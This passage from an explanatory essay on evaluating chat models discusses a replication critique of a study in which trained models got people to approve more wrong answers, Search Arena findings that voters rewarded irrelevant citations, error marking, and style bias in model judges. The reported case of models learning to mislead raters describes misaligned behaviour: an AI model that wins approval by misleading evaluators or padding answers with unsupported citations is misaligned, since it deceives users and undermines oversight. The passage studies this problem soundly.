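Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Chatbot Arena votes, giving both models the full passage. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed near 50%, the level of guessing. With the newer model but without the full passages, accuracy stayed close to guessing. Most of the gain therefore came from the passage. Without it, the reward model had been in the same position as a translation rater who sees neither source nor reference.

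Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human ratings. Their criticism casts doubt on the claim that a standard training process produced the trained models, but it doesn't undo the finding that people approved more wrong answers from them. It affects the programming result less, since the code cut short only about a third of the problems. Wen and colleagues had also found that a model trained directly on correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often.

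### Citations that don't support the answer

A chatbot that searches the web can give readers links to its sources. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes on answers from such chatbots between March and May 2025, in a separate tab of Chatbot Arena.

Longer answers and answers with more citations tended to win. In the same kind of regression as Arena's style control, the coefficients were 0.334 for length and 0.209 for number of citations.

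To find out whether voters cared what the citations contained, the researchers had a language model split the answers from about 800 conversations into claims. The model then labelled the web page cited for each claim as supporting it, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

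Voters seem to have rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as citations that supported the claim. Miroyan and colleagues stress that the analysis is correlational, and the similar figures could have other explanations. An answer with more cited claims probably contains more information, which voters may have wanted. A claim can also be true even if the cited page doesn't support it. And "irrelevant" covers pages on related topics as well as unrelated ones, so even a voter who opened one might have been satisfied.

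Still, the site didn't require anyone to open a link before voting. Citations may even discourage checking if voters take them as proof that someone has already checked the answer. The votes alone can't show whether that happened.

In a further test in the ordinary text arena, people compared answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search. The researchers hid the search version's citations so that they couldn't sway the vote. Voters preferred the search version in 143 of 544 comparisons and the other version in 156, and the remaining 245 were ties. But on requests to look up a fact, voters significantly preferred the search version (p = 0.012). So they responded to something in the text other than the links, which may have been its accuracy or the precise dates and figures that searching adds. Such details make an answer look well informed whether or not they are right.

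### Marking errors in chat answers

The stress answers from Wu and Aji's study show how error marking could change the ranking of answers. Under the MQM weights used for translation, a major error gets 5 penalty points and a minor one gets 1. The answer with major factual errors recommends ten cups of coffee, at least five hours of television, the seminars of an invented doctor, and Floga. If a rater marks all four as major errors, it gets 20 points. The ungrammatical answer gives sound advice but has about six language errors, so it gets 6 points if they are all minor and 18 if half of them are major. Either way it gets a lower penalty than the factually wrong answer, whereas the workers had rated these two kinds of answer almost equally.

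That result depends on the rater spotting the errors. The coffee error is easy to spot, but the doctor seems suspicious only to someone who looks him up. A translation rater compares two texts that should say the same thing, but a chat rater has to decide whether each claim needs checking and then search for evidence. Marking the errors in a long answer could therefore take far longer than voting on it.

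Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 project that trained a language model on feedback about individual spans of text, with separate criteria, instead of one preference for the whole answer. Wen and colleagues, who had asked raters only whether an output was right or wrong, left for later work the question of whether such feedback also makes raters harder to mislead.

The claim-by-claim check in *Search Arena* is close to error marking, except that a language model did the marking after people had voted, so voters did not see the labels before choosing. The check exposed a weakness in the votes. Miroyan and colleagues propose that future evaluations measure factual accuracy and citation support alongside preferences.

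*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) finds that style also sways language models used to judge research ideas. It tests them by changing how an idea is presented while keeping its content the same. The paper also proposes a tool that identifies an idea's stylistic features and warns the judge about them. However, a judge that ignores style can still accept a false claim.

Checking facts before voting would be the closest chat equivalent of reading the source. Voters could see a few claims from each answer, with the evidence for and against them, before choosing. They wouldn't need to check every claim, but checking a random half of the clauses, which was enough for Krishna and colleagues' long summaries, might not be enough for chat answers. One wrong dose could matter more than all the correct medical advice around it, and a random half would miss it half the time.
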